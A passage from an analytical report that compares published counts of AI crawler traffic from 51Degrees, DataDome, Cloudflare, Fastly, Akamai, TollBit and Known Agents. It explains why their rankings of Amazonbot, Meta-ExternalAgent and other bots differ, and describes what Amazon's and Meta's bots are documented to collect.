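Counting sessions instead of pages also affects the comparison between real bots. If Amazonbot reads more pages per session than its rivals, as Known Agents' description of its visits suggests, its lead would be larger in a count of pages.

Suppose Amazonbot reads an average of 20 pages per session and every other AI bot reads an average of five. Amazonbot made 38% of the AI sessions in the 29 May counts, but with these invented averages it would have accounted for 71% of the pages AI bots read.

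The ranking could also change if another bot reads even more pages per session than Amazonbot. The table below shows how many pages per session each of the other bots would have to read to match Amazonbot's total, assuming Amazonbot reads ten.

| Bot | Pages per session needed to match Amazonbot |
|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 10 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 15 |
| AhrefsBot | 30 |
| BingBot | 40 |
| ClaudeBot | 223 |
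| OpenAI's search bot | 498 |

BingBot is unlikely to overtake Amazonbot in total pages fetched, because Known Agents says Amazonbot fetches far more pages per session than a search crawler. Known Agents doesn't compare Amazonbot with Meta-ExternalAgent in this way. Meta-ExternalAgent would need to fetch only about one and a half times as many pages per session as Amazonbot to rank first.

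## Do other measurements agree?

Several other companies publish counts of the AI bots that visit the websites they serve. Meta is at or near the top of most of these counts, but Amazonbot isn't first in any of them. Most of these companies sell bot management, so their totals warrant the same caution as those from 51Degrees.

### Which bots lead the other counts

DataDome, which protects business websites from unwanted bots, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI bots in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that two Meta bots, Meta-ExternalAgent and the AI search crawler meta-webindexer, made 12.4 billion of these requests, or 49.7%. The data come from more than 400 large companies, according to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026).

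Cloudflare publishes statistics from its network on Cloudflare Radar, a public site. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, collected each bot's monthly share up to November 2026. Fastly, another content delivery network, gives figures for January 2026 in *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), and Akamai (2025) names the six busiest AI bots on its network. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, measured bot visits in late 2025, and TechRadar reports the results in *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

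| Source | Websites | Unit and period | Leading bots | Amazonbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome, from Pogorelec | More than 400 large companies | Requests, July to September 2026 | Meta's two crawlers 49.7%; ClaudeBot fourth, ahead of GPTBot | No figure given |
| Known Agents | More than 5,000 sites, each counting equally | Pageviews by bots that collect training data, late 2026 | ClaudeBot 22.6%, Meta-ExternalAgent 15.2% | Third, 12.3% |
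| Cloudflare Radar, from Elbeyoglu | Sites on Cloudflare's network | Requests, November 2026 | Googlebot 26.3%, ClaudeBot 11.7%, Applebot 8.3%, Meta-ExternalAgent 7.8% | Ninth, 4.3% |
| Fastly | About 130,000 web applications | Requests by AI crawlers, January 2026 | GoogleOther 36%, Meta 28%, PetalBot 18% | Not in the top three |
| Akamai | Akamai's customers | AI bot volume, 2025 | Bytespider, Meta-ExternalAgent, ChatGPT-User, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and OAI-SearchBot | Not in the top six |
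| TollBit, from TechRadar | Publishers | Visits, late 2025 | ChatGPT-User, about five times as active as a Meta bot in second place | Not in the top two |

Applebot belongs to Apple, Bytespider to TikTok's owner ByteDance, and PetalBot to the Chinese technology company Huawei. GoogleOther is a general-purpose Google crawler, separate from Googlebot.

Known Agents also adds up training activity by company, which gives Anthropic 22.7%, Meta 15.7% and Amazon 12.3%. In a separate ranking of AI search crawlers, PetalBot is first with 24.9%, meta-webindexer second with 14.0%, and Amazon's Amzn-SearchBot sixth with 9.2%. Amazonbot's figures alone therefore understate Amazon's activity, but Amazon doesn't come first in either ranking.

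The ranking can change within a few months. In the first quarter of 2026, ChatGPT-User was the busiest AI bot on DataDome's network, and Meta's two crawlers together made 37% of AI requests. By the second quarter, the Meta crawlers' share had risen to 51%, or 9.1 billion requests. On Cloudflare's network, Meta-ExternalAgent was second to Googlebot in August, with 14.1%, but it had fallen to 7.8% by November. Cloudflare's autumn figures may be less reliable, because Elbeyoglu found that traffic from six countries, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, had shown an almost identical mix of bots since late September. Cloudflare hasn't identified the cause.

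51Degrees also found that Amazon's and Meta's bots together made most of the AI bot visits. Only DataDome's count comes close to this result. Meta's two crawlers made nearly half of the AI requests DataDome counted, and Amazon would need only 0.3% for the two companies to reach 50%. On Fastly's network, however, GoogleOther and PetalBot made 54% of AI crawler requests, so Amazon's and Meta's crawlers could have made at most 46%. On Cloudflare's network, Meta-ExternalAgent and Amazonbot made 12.1% of the requests in November, and would have made only 18% if Googlebot and Bingbot were excluded from the total.

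### Comparing the same two bots

Percentages from different sources are hard to compare because each source uses a different total. Dividing Amazonbot's figure by Meta-ExternalAgent's figure from the same source cancels out the total, so the result doesn't depend on which other bots that source counts.

| Source and period | Amazonbot's activity for every 100 requests, pageviews or visits by Meta-ExternalAgent |
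|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2024 | About 1,100 |
| Cloudflare Radar, from TechnologyChecker, July to September 2025 | 80 |
| 51Degrees, year to 29 May 2026 | 141 |
| Cloudflare Radar, from TechnologyChecker, April to June 2026 | 40 |
| Cloudflare Radar, from Elbeyoglu, November 2026 | 55 |
| Known Agents, late 2026 | 81 |

On Cloudflare's network, Amazonbot's share of AI and search crawling fell from 10.2% in July 2024 to 5.9% in July 2025, while the share of Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, rose from 0.9% to 7.5%. Meta's crawler was ahead there both early in 51Degrees' study year and at its end, so the different dates of the studies don't explain why 51Degrees found Amazonbot in first place.

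The measurements differ even more for ClaudeBot. In 51Degrees' data, Amazonbot made about 22 times as many visits as ClaudeBot. On Cloudflare's network, ClaudeBot made 1.5 times as many requests as Amazonbot in the third quarter of 2025, and 2.7 times as many in the second quarter of 2026. On Known Agents' sites, ClaudeBot made almost twice as many pageviews as Amazonbot.

### Why the rankings differ

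#### A few large websites can decide the order

Suppose a company measures ten websites. Eight are small, with 10,000 pageviews each, and two are large shops, with a million each. Bot A mostly reads product pages, and Bot B reads everything.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pageviews on each small site | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Pageviews on each large shop | 60,000 (6%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Total on all ten sites | 120,800 | 43,200 |
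| Share of all pageviews | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the ten sites' percentages | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Bot A leads if the company adds up all the pageviews, because the two shops have most of them. If the company averages the sites' percentages instead, Bot B leads, because the eight small sites outnumber the shops. Without the shops, Bot B would also lead in total pageviews, by 3,200 to 800.

Known Agents averages across sites, so a small blog counts as much as a large shop. Its ranking describes what the typical site in its sample sees. The other sources appear to add up traffic, which better measures the total load but lets big clients dominate the results.

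Akamai found that the 20 customers with the most AI bot traffic received a disproportionate share of the total and accounted for most of its growth in December 2025. Their AI bot traffic rose by 203 million requests a day. If Amazonbot's traffic is similarly concentrated on a few of 51Degrees' largest clients, it could rank first overall even if other bots lead on most clients' sites. 51Degrees could check this by publishing the ranking without its largest clients, or with each client weighted equally.

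#### Bots prefer different types of website

In Fastly's figures, the leading bot varies by industry. GPTBot led on travel sites in January 2026, Meta's crawler on technology companies' sites, and ChatGPT-User on publishers' sites. The leader also varies by region, with Meta's crawler first in Latin America and GoogleOther first in Asia and the Pacific.

Amazonbot also ranks higher in some industries than in others. In Cloudflare's industry breakdown, it was the second most active AI bot on computer and electronics websites, after GPTBot. The two accounted for more than 40% of AI crawling on those sites, while ClaudeBot and Meta-ExternalAgent accounted for 13.9% each. 51Degrees' clients include technology companies, so Amazonbot's lead in its data may partly reflect those companies' share of the traffic. 51Degrees hasn't published results by industry.

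#### The list of bots changes the percentages

In May 2025, Cloudflare compared AI crawlers, excluding search crawlers such as Googlebot. GPTBot made 30% of the requests and Meta-ExternalAgent made 19%. The company's comparison for July 2025 included Googlebot and Bingbot in the total, which lowered the same two bots' shares to 11.7% and 7.5%. GPTBot made about 1.6 times as many requests as Meta-ExternalAgent in both comparisons.

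Which crawlers a study counts as AI bots can determine which bot ranks first overall. Googlebot leads Cloudflare's ranking, but it can't appear in Fastly's because Fastly deliberately doesn't count search crawlers as AI bots. This difference doesn't explain why Amazonbot is ahead of Meta-ExternalAgent in one study and behind it in others, because the studies that compare the two include both.

A list can also change between two reports from the same company. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta made 52% of AI crawler requests on Fastly's network in the second quarter of 2025, Google 23% and OpenAI 20%, which left about 5% for all other operators, including Huawei. By January 2026, Huawei's PetalBot alone made 18%, and Meta's share had fallen to 28%. Either PetalBot's activity grew very quickly, or Fastly had begun to count it as an AI crawler.

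#### Requests, sessions and reach measure different things

All the leading counts except 51Degrees' and TollBit's use requests or pageviews. If Amazonbot reads unusually many pages per session, as Known Agents says, it should have a larger share of those counts than of a count of sessions, but it ranks lower in them.

The way 51Degrees forms sessions could explain this if Amazonbot spreads its work over many IP addresses, but the effect would have to be large to explain ClaudeBot's low rank. On Known Agents' sites, ClaudeBot makes 1.8 times as many pageviews as Amazonbot. If the same activity produced 22 Amazonbot sessions for each ClaudeBot session, ClaudeBot would have to read about 40 times as many pages per session.

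A crawler can make many requests and still reach few pages if it keeps returning to the same ones. In Fastly's data for the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI came third by volume, but its GPTBot visited 95% of the domains Fastly studied, more than any other AI crawler, according to SiliconANGLE. Search Engine Journal reports a similar result from a Cloudflare sample taken in October and November 2025. GPTBot successfully fetched 3.6% of the different pages in that sample, while Meta-ExternalAgent and ClaudeBot fetched 2.4% each.

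#### Some sites already refuse the bots

A crawler that obeys robots.txt doesn't request pages from a site that refuses it, so that site counts fewer of its requests. Other sites answer the crawler's requests with an error code, and Cloudflare's shares include those failed requests.

Elbeyoglu reports what share of each bot's requests received an error in the 400s, the range for pages that are missing or off limits. In November 2026 it was 33.6% for Meta-ExternalAgent and 4.6% for ShapBot, a crawler from the data supplier Parallel. Without these requests, ShapBot would be ahead of Meta-ExternalAgent, with 6.2% of the original total (down from 6.5%) against 5.2% (down from 7.8%).

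Blocking is unlikely to explain Amazonbot's lead over Meta-ExternalAgent in 51Degrees' data. Known Agents checked the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading websites and found that 17.8% block Amazonbot and 19.9% block Meta-ExternalAgent. 51Degrees' clients may block the two bots at somewhat different rates, but the difference would have to be much larger to reverse the bots' order.

The most plausible causes of the disagreement are 51Degrees' mix of clients and how it forms sessions, but it hasn't published enough to test either. Until it does, Amazonbot's first place is best read as a result about 51Degrees' clients. Meta's high position is better supported because several unrelated networks show it.

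### Four totals that can all be true

Published estimates of bot traffic range from a few per cent to more than half. Much of the difference comes from what the percentage measures.

| Figure | Which bots | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% (Cloudflare) | All bots | Requests for HTML pages | June 2026 |
| 35.5% (Cloudflare) | All bots | All requests | July to September 2026 |
| 13% (51Degrees) | AI bots | Sessions | May 2026 |
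| 3.1% (TollBit) | AI bots | Visits by people and AI bots | Late 2025 |

The 57.2% comes from Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026), and later readings in other reports were slightly higher. The 35.5% comes from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare Radar.

#### Why Cloudflare has two figures

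A page's HTML file contains its text and structure. To show the page, a person's browser also requests images, scripts and other files, but many bots need only the HTML. Bots can therefore make most of the requests for HTML even when people make most of the requests overall.

In June, when bots had 57.2% of HTML requests, they had 34.8% of all requests. An invented example shows how both figures could arise. Out of 1,000 HTML requests, 572 come from bots and 428 from people. Suppose a bot makes an average of four requests for each page, including the HTML, and a person's browser makes ten:

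- Bots: 572 × 4 = 2,288 requests
- People: 428 × 10 = 4,280 requests

Bots then make 2,288 of 6,568 requests, or 34.8%. The numbers four and ten are arbitrary, and any pair would give the same percentage if browsers made two and a half times as many requests per page as bots.

The first figure is more useful for learning who reads pages, and the second for learning how many requests servers handle. Neither is a count of sessions, which is what 51Degrees measures.

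#### Why 57% is not the share of AI traffic

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, attributed the June figure to very fast growth in "agentic traffic" when he announced it. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) also says that agent traffic crossed a threshold and that "more than 50% of traffic on the Internet is now non-human". Readers could easily conclude that AI systems generate more than half of all traffic.

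That conclusion is mistaken because the 57% covers only requests for HTML pages and includes every type of bot, among them search crawlers, SEO crawlers, programs that check whether a site is working, and attackers' scanners. Experts on IBM's podcast also urged caution about what the figure means, according to IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026).

AI bots make a much smaller share of requests than all bots combined. Cloudflare (2025) found that AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, and Googlebot made 4.5%. Even if the 4.2% share had tripled by June 2026, it would have been 12.6%, less than a quarter of the bot total.

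A later measurement broadly agrees, but it covers only bots whose identity Cloudflare has verified. AI crawlers, AI search bots and AI assistants made 32.5% of those bots' requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker. Unverified bots could include disguised AI scrapers, so the AI share of all bot traffic remains unknown.

#### How 13% compares with other AI totals

TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last months of 2025, or 3.1% of the combined total. At the start of 2025 it had counted one for every 200, so the share was rising quickly and may have been higher by May 2026, the month for which 51Degrees reported 13%. The two companies' lists of AI bots also differ. Without BingBot and AhrefsBot, 51Degrees' figure would be about 9%.

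Known Agents provides a closer comparison. Bots it recognises make 34% of pageviews on its sites, and 29% of that bot traffic is AI-related. Multiplying the two gives the AI share of all pageviews:

0.34 × 0.29 = 9.9%

The result is close to the 9% that 51Degrees found under a similar definition, since Known Agents doesn't class BingBot or AhrefsBot as AI bots either. The match may be partly coincidence, because one source counts pageviews and the other counts sessions. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for a single customer, with AI agents making up 9.75% of its traffic over 30 days.

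The study's figure of 7% of all visits for Amazon and Meta has less support. Known Agents lists Amazonbot at 1.7% and Meta-ExternalAgent at 2.1%. These must be shares of bot pageviews, because the 15 busiest bots' shares add up to 54%, and bots make only 34% of all pageviews. Multiplying by 34% gives the two crawlers about 0.6% and 0.7% of all pageviews, or 1.3% together.

The smaller base also means that the earlier estimates of spoofing on Known Agents' sites, about 5% or 6%, are too low. Fake visits make up roughly 18% of the pageviews under Googlebot's name, 14% of those under Meta-ExternalAgent's and at most about 17% of those under Amazonbot's. These rates are still well below the 41% at which Amazon and Meta would lose their majority in 51Degrees' data.

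Some networks report far less AI bot traffic. In Fastly's January data, bots made 49% of requests, and 99% of those bot requests came from what Fastly calls unwanted bots, such as scanners and programs it can't identify. AI bots made 8% of the remaining bot requests, which is less than 0.1% of all requests. Fastly's count includes requests to APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, so its total contains a lot of traffic unrelated to reading web pages. Akamai's *AI bot traffic skyrockets by 300% in one year* (2025) puts AI bots at nearly 1% of bot traffic.

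#### Where the measurement takes place

Total bot shares also depend on which part of the internet a company can see. Thales, a French security company, puts bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 report. According to TechnologyChecker, such figures come from the applications these companies protect, including login and checkout pages, which attract many automated attacks.

Location has an even greater effect. In Cloudflare's data for June 2026, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico. Singapore has many data centres, where bots often run, while Mexico's traffic comes mostly from people on phones.

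Results differ even within one network. Fastly keeps copies of popular pages on its own servers and passes other requests on to the website. Bots made 47% of the requests it could answer from a copy and 60% of those it passed on. A website owner looking only at their own server log would therefore see a higher bot share than the share across the whole network. The analyst Rudy Yang points out in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that no company has access to traffic across the entire web.

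### How fast is AI bot traffic growing?

Every source that publishes a growth rate for overall AI traffic shows an increase, but the rates cover different periods. The last column below converts each rise in traffic to a yearly rate, assuming growth over a shorter period continued at the same pace.

| Source | What grew | Period | Reported growth | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly | AI bot requests | January to May 2026 | About 30% | 2.2 times |
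| HUMAN Security | AI-driven traffic | 2025 | 187% | 2.9 times |
| Akamai | AI bot traffic | Year to late 2025 | 300% | 4 times |
| DataDome | AI bot requests | First to third quarter of 2026 | About 105% | 4.2 times |

Fastly published its rate in *AI traffic grew 6.5x faster than human traffic this year* (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) describes the result from HUMAN Security, another company that protects websites from bots, as a near tripling. DataDome's growth figure combines increases of 45% in the second quarter and 41.5% in the third.

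The table leaves out 51Degrees' 62.5% because that is growth in the AI bots' share of sessions, not in their number.

Fastly used the most careful method of those described. It followed a fixed group of customers, so new clients couldn't raise the total, and left out some known bursts of automated traffic. DataDome's second-quarter report mentions no such adjustment. If DataDome gained several large clients during the year, their existing bot traffic would look like growth. Fastly's rate may therefore better reflect what happened on a typical site, though its customers could also differ from DataDome's.

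Fastly found that AI requests grew about 6.5 times as fast as human traffic, which means human traffic grew by roughly 4.6% between January and May. But TollBit found that human visits to its publishers' sites fell by about 5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. On those sites, AI bots' share of visits would have risen even without more bot visits.

#### Large percentages from small beginnings

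HUMAN Security also reported that traffic from AI agents, which click links and fill in forms for a user, grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. Training crawlers still produced 67.5% of AI traffic, according to Osmonbekov, though their share was shrinking.

Requests from AI agents that use a browser grew quickly in DataDome's data but added little to total AI bot traffic. They rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September. Meta's new assistant, Muse, made about a third of the September requests after its full release on the 22nd. DataDome recorded an average of about 8.3 billion AI bot requests a month that quarter, so September's browser-agent requests equaled only about 0.7% of an average month's total.

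AI visits are also shifting from training towards search. TollBit found that training crawls fell about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by AI search crawlers rose about 59%. On Cloudflare's network, crawling for AI search grew from 2.6% of AI bot requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in November, according to Elbeyoglu. GPTBot's share fell from 12.6% to 6.8% over the same months, while the share of OpenAI's search crawler rose from 1.7% to 5.3%. A ranking that includes only training crawlers would miss much of this growth in search crawling.

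#### When the labels change

Some reported growth may come from changes in measurement. The share of all requests that Cloudflare attributed to bots rose from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later. But on 24 September 2026 alone, it jumped by about two percentage points, with increases in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, because bots are unlikely to become more active in unrelated countries on the same day.

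Fastly's totals show a much larger jump. Bots made about 29% of requests in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025). By January 2026, their share was 49%. Cloudflare's bot share hardly changed in that time, from 30.1% to 29.6%. Unless bot traffic changed very differently for Fastly's customers than for Cloudflare's, much of the increase probably came from a change in what Fastly counted.

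## What do Amazon and Meta collect web pages for?

Amazon and Meta collect web pages to train AI models and to answer people's questions. Each company runs several bots and describes them in public documentation. Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent, which ranked highest in 51Degrees' study, are their main training crawlers, but both also have other uses. Neither company explains why its bots visit so often. Outsiders have offered explanations, some better supported than others.

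### Amazon's bots

Amazon describes three bots in documentation that it last modified on 26 October 2026. It uses one of them, Amazonbot, to improve its products and services and give customers more accurate information, and it may train its AI models on the pages Amazonbot collects.

Amazon doesn't name any product that relies on Amazonbot, but other sources do. MediaPost lists the voice assistant Alexa, the shopping assistant Rufus and product search. Known Agents lists Alexa, Kindle and Amazon Shopping. These uses are plausible.

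Amzn-SearchBot is Amazon's AI search crawler. If a site admits it, the site's pages can appear in search results in products such as Alexa. Amzn-User is a fetcher that may open a page when someone asks Alexa a question that needs up-to-date information. Amazon says neither bot collects pages to train *generative* AI models. That wording would still allow Amazon to train other kinds of model on the pages, such as one that ranks search results.

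Outsiders haven't always been clear on how Amazonbot differs from Amzn-SearchBot. In 2025, Known Agents classed Amazonbot as an AI search crawler that helped Alexa answer questions, but now classes it as a training crawler.

Amazon says that Amazonbot and Amzn-SearchBot follow robots.txt, while Amzn-User may not follow every rule because a person's question can trigger its visits. Amzn-SearchBot also has an unusual policy for sites that don't mention it. If such a site admits other search bots, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules written for them. Consider this file:

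```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name. The owner has allowed Google and refused everyone else, which would normally keep Amzn-SearchBot out. Under Amazon's policy, however, the bot can follow the lines for Googlebot and read the whole site unless the owner refuses it by name.

Site owners can also add a "noarchive" tag to a single page, which Amazon treats as an instruction not to train models on that page. A crawler has to fetch the page to read the tag, so adding it may not reduce the number of visits. Amazon's bots ignore "crawl-delay", a robots.txt line that specifies how long crawlers should wait between requests. If they can't fetch a site's robots.txt file, they behave as if the site had none.

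### Meta's bots

Meta's documentation, last updated on 21 May 2026, describes five crawlers. Meta uses one of them, Meta-ExternalAgent, for indexing content to improve its products and for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. The documentation introduces these uses with "such as", so there may be others.

Meta listed the bot Meta-ExternalAgent on its developer website in late July 2024 without an announcement, according to Fortune (2024), which dated the change using copies saved by the Internet Archive. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta trains its generative models on publicly available online content.

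Meta's AI search crawler, meta-webindexer, improves search results in the Meta AI assistant. Meta says that sites that allow the crawler help Meta AI cite and link to their pages. Meta-ExternalFetcher opens individual links at a user's request, and Meta also uses it to test and improve AI agents that complete tasks on websites.

The oldest bot, facebookexternalhit, collects a page's title, description and picture for a preview when someone shares a link to it on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger. The fifth crawler, Meta-ExternalAds, collects pages for advertising and other business products.

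A publisher can block Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects pages for both training and indexing, and still admit meta-webindexer. PPC Land, a marketing news site that criticises Meta for giving one bot both jobs, therefore goes too far when it says a publisher can't refuse training and still appear in Meta AI's answers. But blocking Meta-ExternalAgent would still lose the publisher whatever indexing that bot does, and Meta doesn't say which products depend on it.

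| Bot | Stated purpose | Do the pages train AI models? | Stated robots.txt policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Improving Amazon's products and services | They may | Follows it |
| Amzn-SearchBot | Search in products such as Alexa | Not generative models | Follows it; may use the rules for other search bots |
| Amzn-User | Live pages for users' questions | Not generative models | May not follow every rule |
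| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training models and indexing content | Yes, among other uses | A site can refuse it; no stated exceptions |
| meta-webindexer | Search results in Meta AI | Meta doesn't say | A site can refuse it; no stated exceptions |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Links that users ask for; improving AI agents | Meta doesn't say | May bypass it |
| facebookexternalhit | Previews of shared links | Meta doesn't say | May bypass it for security and integrity checks |

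In *Meta's robots and crawlers*, 51Degrees marks Meta-ExternalAgent, meta-webindexer and Meta-ExternalFetcher as AI, but not facebookexternalhit or Meta-ExternalAds. It therefore probably included meta-webindexer among the study's 72 bots. If so, meta-webindexer made fewer sessions on 29 May than BingBot, which ranked fourth with 1.62 million.

### Why do Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent visit so often?

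The two bots together made about 7% of all visits in 51Degrees' data, and most of the AI bot visits. A good explanation of those visits has to fit these two bots and the year to 29 May 2026, but much of the available evidence is about Meta's other crawler or later months.

#### Have other companies already collected what they need?

According to MediaPost, 51Degrees assumes that companies with low bot counts have more mature technology and have already taken most of the information they need. Benjamin similarly suggests that OpenAI may have collected most of the open web by May 2025. On this view, Amazon and Meta are still catching up.

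But in November 2025, Rob Lester, a data scientist at Akamai, used the same argument to explain the opposite ranking. He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated AI bot traffic on Akamai's network, while Google and Meta generated less than readers might expect, because the large technology companies had been cataloguing the internet for years and already had most of the data. If Meta already had most of the pages then, a lack of pages can't explain its heavy crawling in the 2026 study, unless its needs changed greatly within months. Without separate evidence of what each company holds, the argument could be used to explain almost any ranking.

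The timing also casts doubt on the idea that OpenAI had collected most of the web by May 2025. Cloudflare found that GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, accounted for 11.7% of AI and search crawling on its network in July 2025, up from 4.7% in July 2024. ClaudeBot's share rose from 6% to nearly 10% over the same period.

Anthropic's crawling remained heavy in 2026. ClaudeBot is the top training crawler on Known Agents' sites, and it overtook GPTBot on DataDome's network in the third quarter.

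OpenAI may later have slowed its collection of training data. GPTBot's share on Cloudflare's network fell by almost half between January and November 2026, though that may be because other bots became busier. Either way, the 0.09% that prompted the explanation probably covers only OpenAI's search crawler.

The idea that some companies have finished collecting is therefore a guess, and the evidence from Anthropic counts against it.

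#### Do the bots return for fresh pages?

A training dataset can use an old copy of a page, but an assistant that answers questions about prices or news needs a recent one, which can require many more visits. Copying a 10,000-page site once takes 10,000 requests, while refreshing every page weekly takes 520,000 a year.

Some crawlers return to pages to pick up changes. Amzn-SearchBot often requests several pages in a burst, and its activity usually increases when a site's content changes or Amazon refreshes the index, according to Known Agents' *What is Amzn-SearchBot?*. But PPC Land reports that Cloudflare found more than half of bot crawl traffic fetched pages that hadn't changed. That figure covers many operators' bots, so the proportion for Amazon and Meta could be higher or lower.

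The best evidence that AI search increases crawling comes from Meta. DataDome published separate counts for its two crawlers in the first half of 2026:

| Bot | Requests, January to March | Requests, April to June | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 3.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.2 billion |
| meta-webindexer | 1.4 billion | 3.75 billion | 2.35 billion |
| All AI bots | 12.2 billion | 17.7 billion | 5.5 billion |

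Meta's two crawlers accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth in AI bot requests, and meta-webindexer contributed slightly more of it than Meta-ExternalAgent.

In June, meta-webindexer made more requests than Meta-ExternalAgent for the first time. DataDome suggested that Meta was investing more in answering questions, but warned that one month's result might be a fluctuation. During the summer, meta-webindexer seems to have fallen behind again, but it overtook Meta-ExternalAgent again in September. Pogorelec reports this as a sign of continued investment in AI answers.

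Another set of crawl logs shows an even sharper rise at a different time. According to PPC Land, meta-webindexer made about 2.2% of tracked AI crawler requests in mid-July 2026 and 37.8% on 9 August. The different timing suggests that Meta crawls different groups of sites in waves. It also makes a single month on one network weak evidence of a trend, though both sources show that the crawler became much busier during 2026.

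In 2024, Meta was reportedly developing a search engine for its chatbot so that it would depend less on Google and Microsoft, and had been working on the index for at least eight months, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly developing a search engine for its chatbot*. In August 2026, Pieter Levels posted screenshots of heavy Meta crawling on his sites and repeated an allegation that Meta was building a search index for its AI, as covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Meta/Facebook Crawling Web & May Be Building Search Engine* (2026). The screenshots show that Meta's crawler visited his sites, but they don't show whether it was collecting pages for a search index.

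Visits by fetchers support the same conclusion. On the sites that Known Agents monitors, OpenAI makes 72.5% of the pageviews by AI fetchers, Meta 0.2% and Amazon 0.1%, so users' questions don't directly cause much of Amazon's or Meta's declared crawling. Their assistants may instead answer from pages that the companies have already indexed, which would require a lot of crawling in advance. They may also get results from another company's search engine, in which case we couldn't infer anything about Amazon's or Meta's own indexes from the low fetcher counts.

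The need for fresh pages is a well-supported explanation for meta-webindexer's growth, but a less certain one for the bots at the top of 51Degrees' ranking. Meta's 2.9% of all visits came from Meta-ExternalAgent alone, and the study ended before meta-webindexer first took the lead in June. Meta-ExternalAgent also indexes pages, so some of its visits may be for fresh content, but Meta doesn't say how many.

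The evidence for Amazonbot is indirect. Giving customers "more accurate information" could require current pages, even though Amazon has a separate search crawler. Amazon also has a programme, Amazon Content Partners, that offers benefits such as hosting credits to owners of independent US websites who allow it "continued access" to their content. Amazon evidently wants more than a single copy of these sites. But it opened the programme's preview in June 2026, after the study's data ended, and the offer doesn't show how often Amazonbot returned to sites before then.

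#### Does Amazonbot make unusually broad sweeps?

The broad sweeps that Known Agents describes would explain why a website owner suddenly sees thousands of requests from Amazonbot. But 51Degrees counted sessions, so the sweeps would raise Amazonbot's share only if 51Degrees' software split each sweep into many sessions.

The published figures show no sign of a large Amazonbot sweep on 29 May that could have raised the count for that day. Amazonbot's session count that day, divided by its yearly share, was only 3% to 10% higher than the same ratio for Meta-ExternalAgent, ClaudeBot and OpenAI's search bot.

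Sweeps are therefore a well-documented habit of Amazonbot, but their effect on the ranking is unknown.

#### Is Amazon interested in shops?

Amazon is a retailer, and 51Degrees' clients include other retailers. Amazonbot might visit their websites often to read product pages. That would fit MediaPost's statement that the bot supports product search.

Known Agents' data offer little support for this idea. The five types of website that Amazonbot visits most are arts and entertainment, law and government, internet and telecoms, food and drink, and news. Shopping isn't among them, and it comes last in Known Agents' list of the 13 types that training bots of all kinds visit most.

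Amazon also visits shops under the name AmazonBuyForMe to read product pages for its Buy For Me service. These visits wouldn't be part of Amazonbot's 4.1%.

These results don't rule out the explanation. Known Agents gives every site equal weight, so its figures would hardly change if Amazonbot crawled a few very large online shops heavily.

Amazonbot's high share could come partly from 51Degrees' telecoms and media clients instead of the shops. The same list includes telecoms and news among the types of website Amazonbot visits most. Both explanations remain guesses until 51Degrees publishes results by industry.

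#### Do some bots do several jobs under one name?

Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI each use separate bots for training, AI search and users' questions. Pogorelec notes that the separation lets a publisher refuse training and remain available to AI search. It also affects rankings of bots. If two companies make the same number of visits, but one uses a single bot and the other splits them equally among three, the single bot will appear three times as active as each of the other three.

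Meta-ExternalAgent collects pages for both training and indexing, which gives it an advantage in a ranking. Part of its high count may come from indexing, which OpenAI does with a separate bot, OAI-SearchBot. Meta doesn't publish how much of the bot's activity serves each purpose, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Amazon runs more bots than the three in its main documentation. Known Agents lists NovaAct, an AI agent that uses a web browser, and bedrockbot, which collects pages for customers building their own AI applications. Cloudflare's *Amazon AdBot* describes another bot that checks whether advertisers' pages comply with Amazon's policies. Dividing the work among several names lowers Amazonbot's own count, so it can't explain why that count is high.

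Figures for individual bots are unreliable for comparing companies. On Known Agents' sites, Amazonbot accounts for 1.7% of bot pageviews, but all of Amazon's bots together account for 3.6%, the same as OpenAI's. In 51Degrees' published figures, Amazonbot's share is about 46 times the 0.09% figure, which probably covers only one OpenAI bot. The two sources cover different websites and use different units of measurement, but some of the apparent gap between the companies comes from comparing only one bot from each.

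When Known Agents adds up all of Meta's bots, Meta remains ahead of both companies, with 8.0% of bot pageviews. Its busiest bot, facebookexternalhit, accounts for 3.2% and is mainly used to make link previews. A website owner who sees many visits from Meta therefore can't assume that most are for AI.

### How many of the pages train AI models?

Visit counts don't measure how much of the content is used to train models. Known Agents tells site owners that Amazonbot came because their content matched Amazon's criteria for a training dataset. Amazon itself says only that it may use what Amazonbot collects for training. It could use some pages only for its other products, and it says it doesn't train on pages with a noarchive tag.

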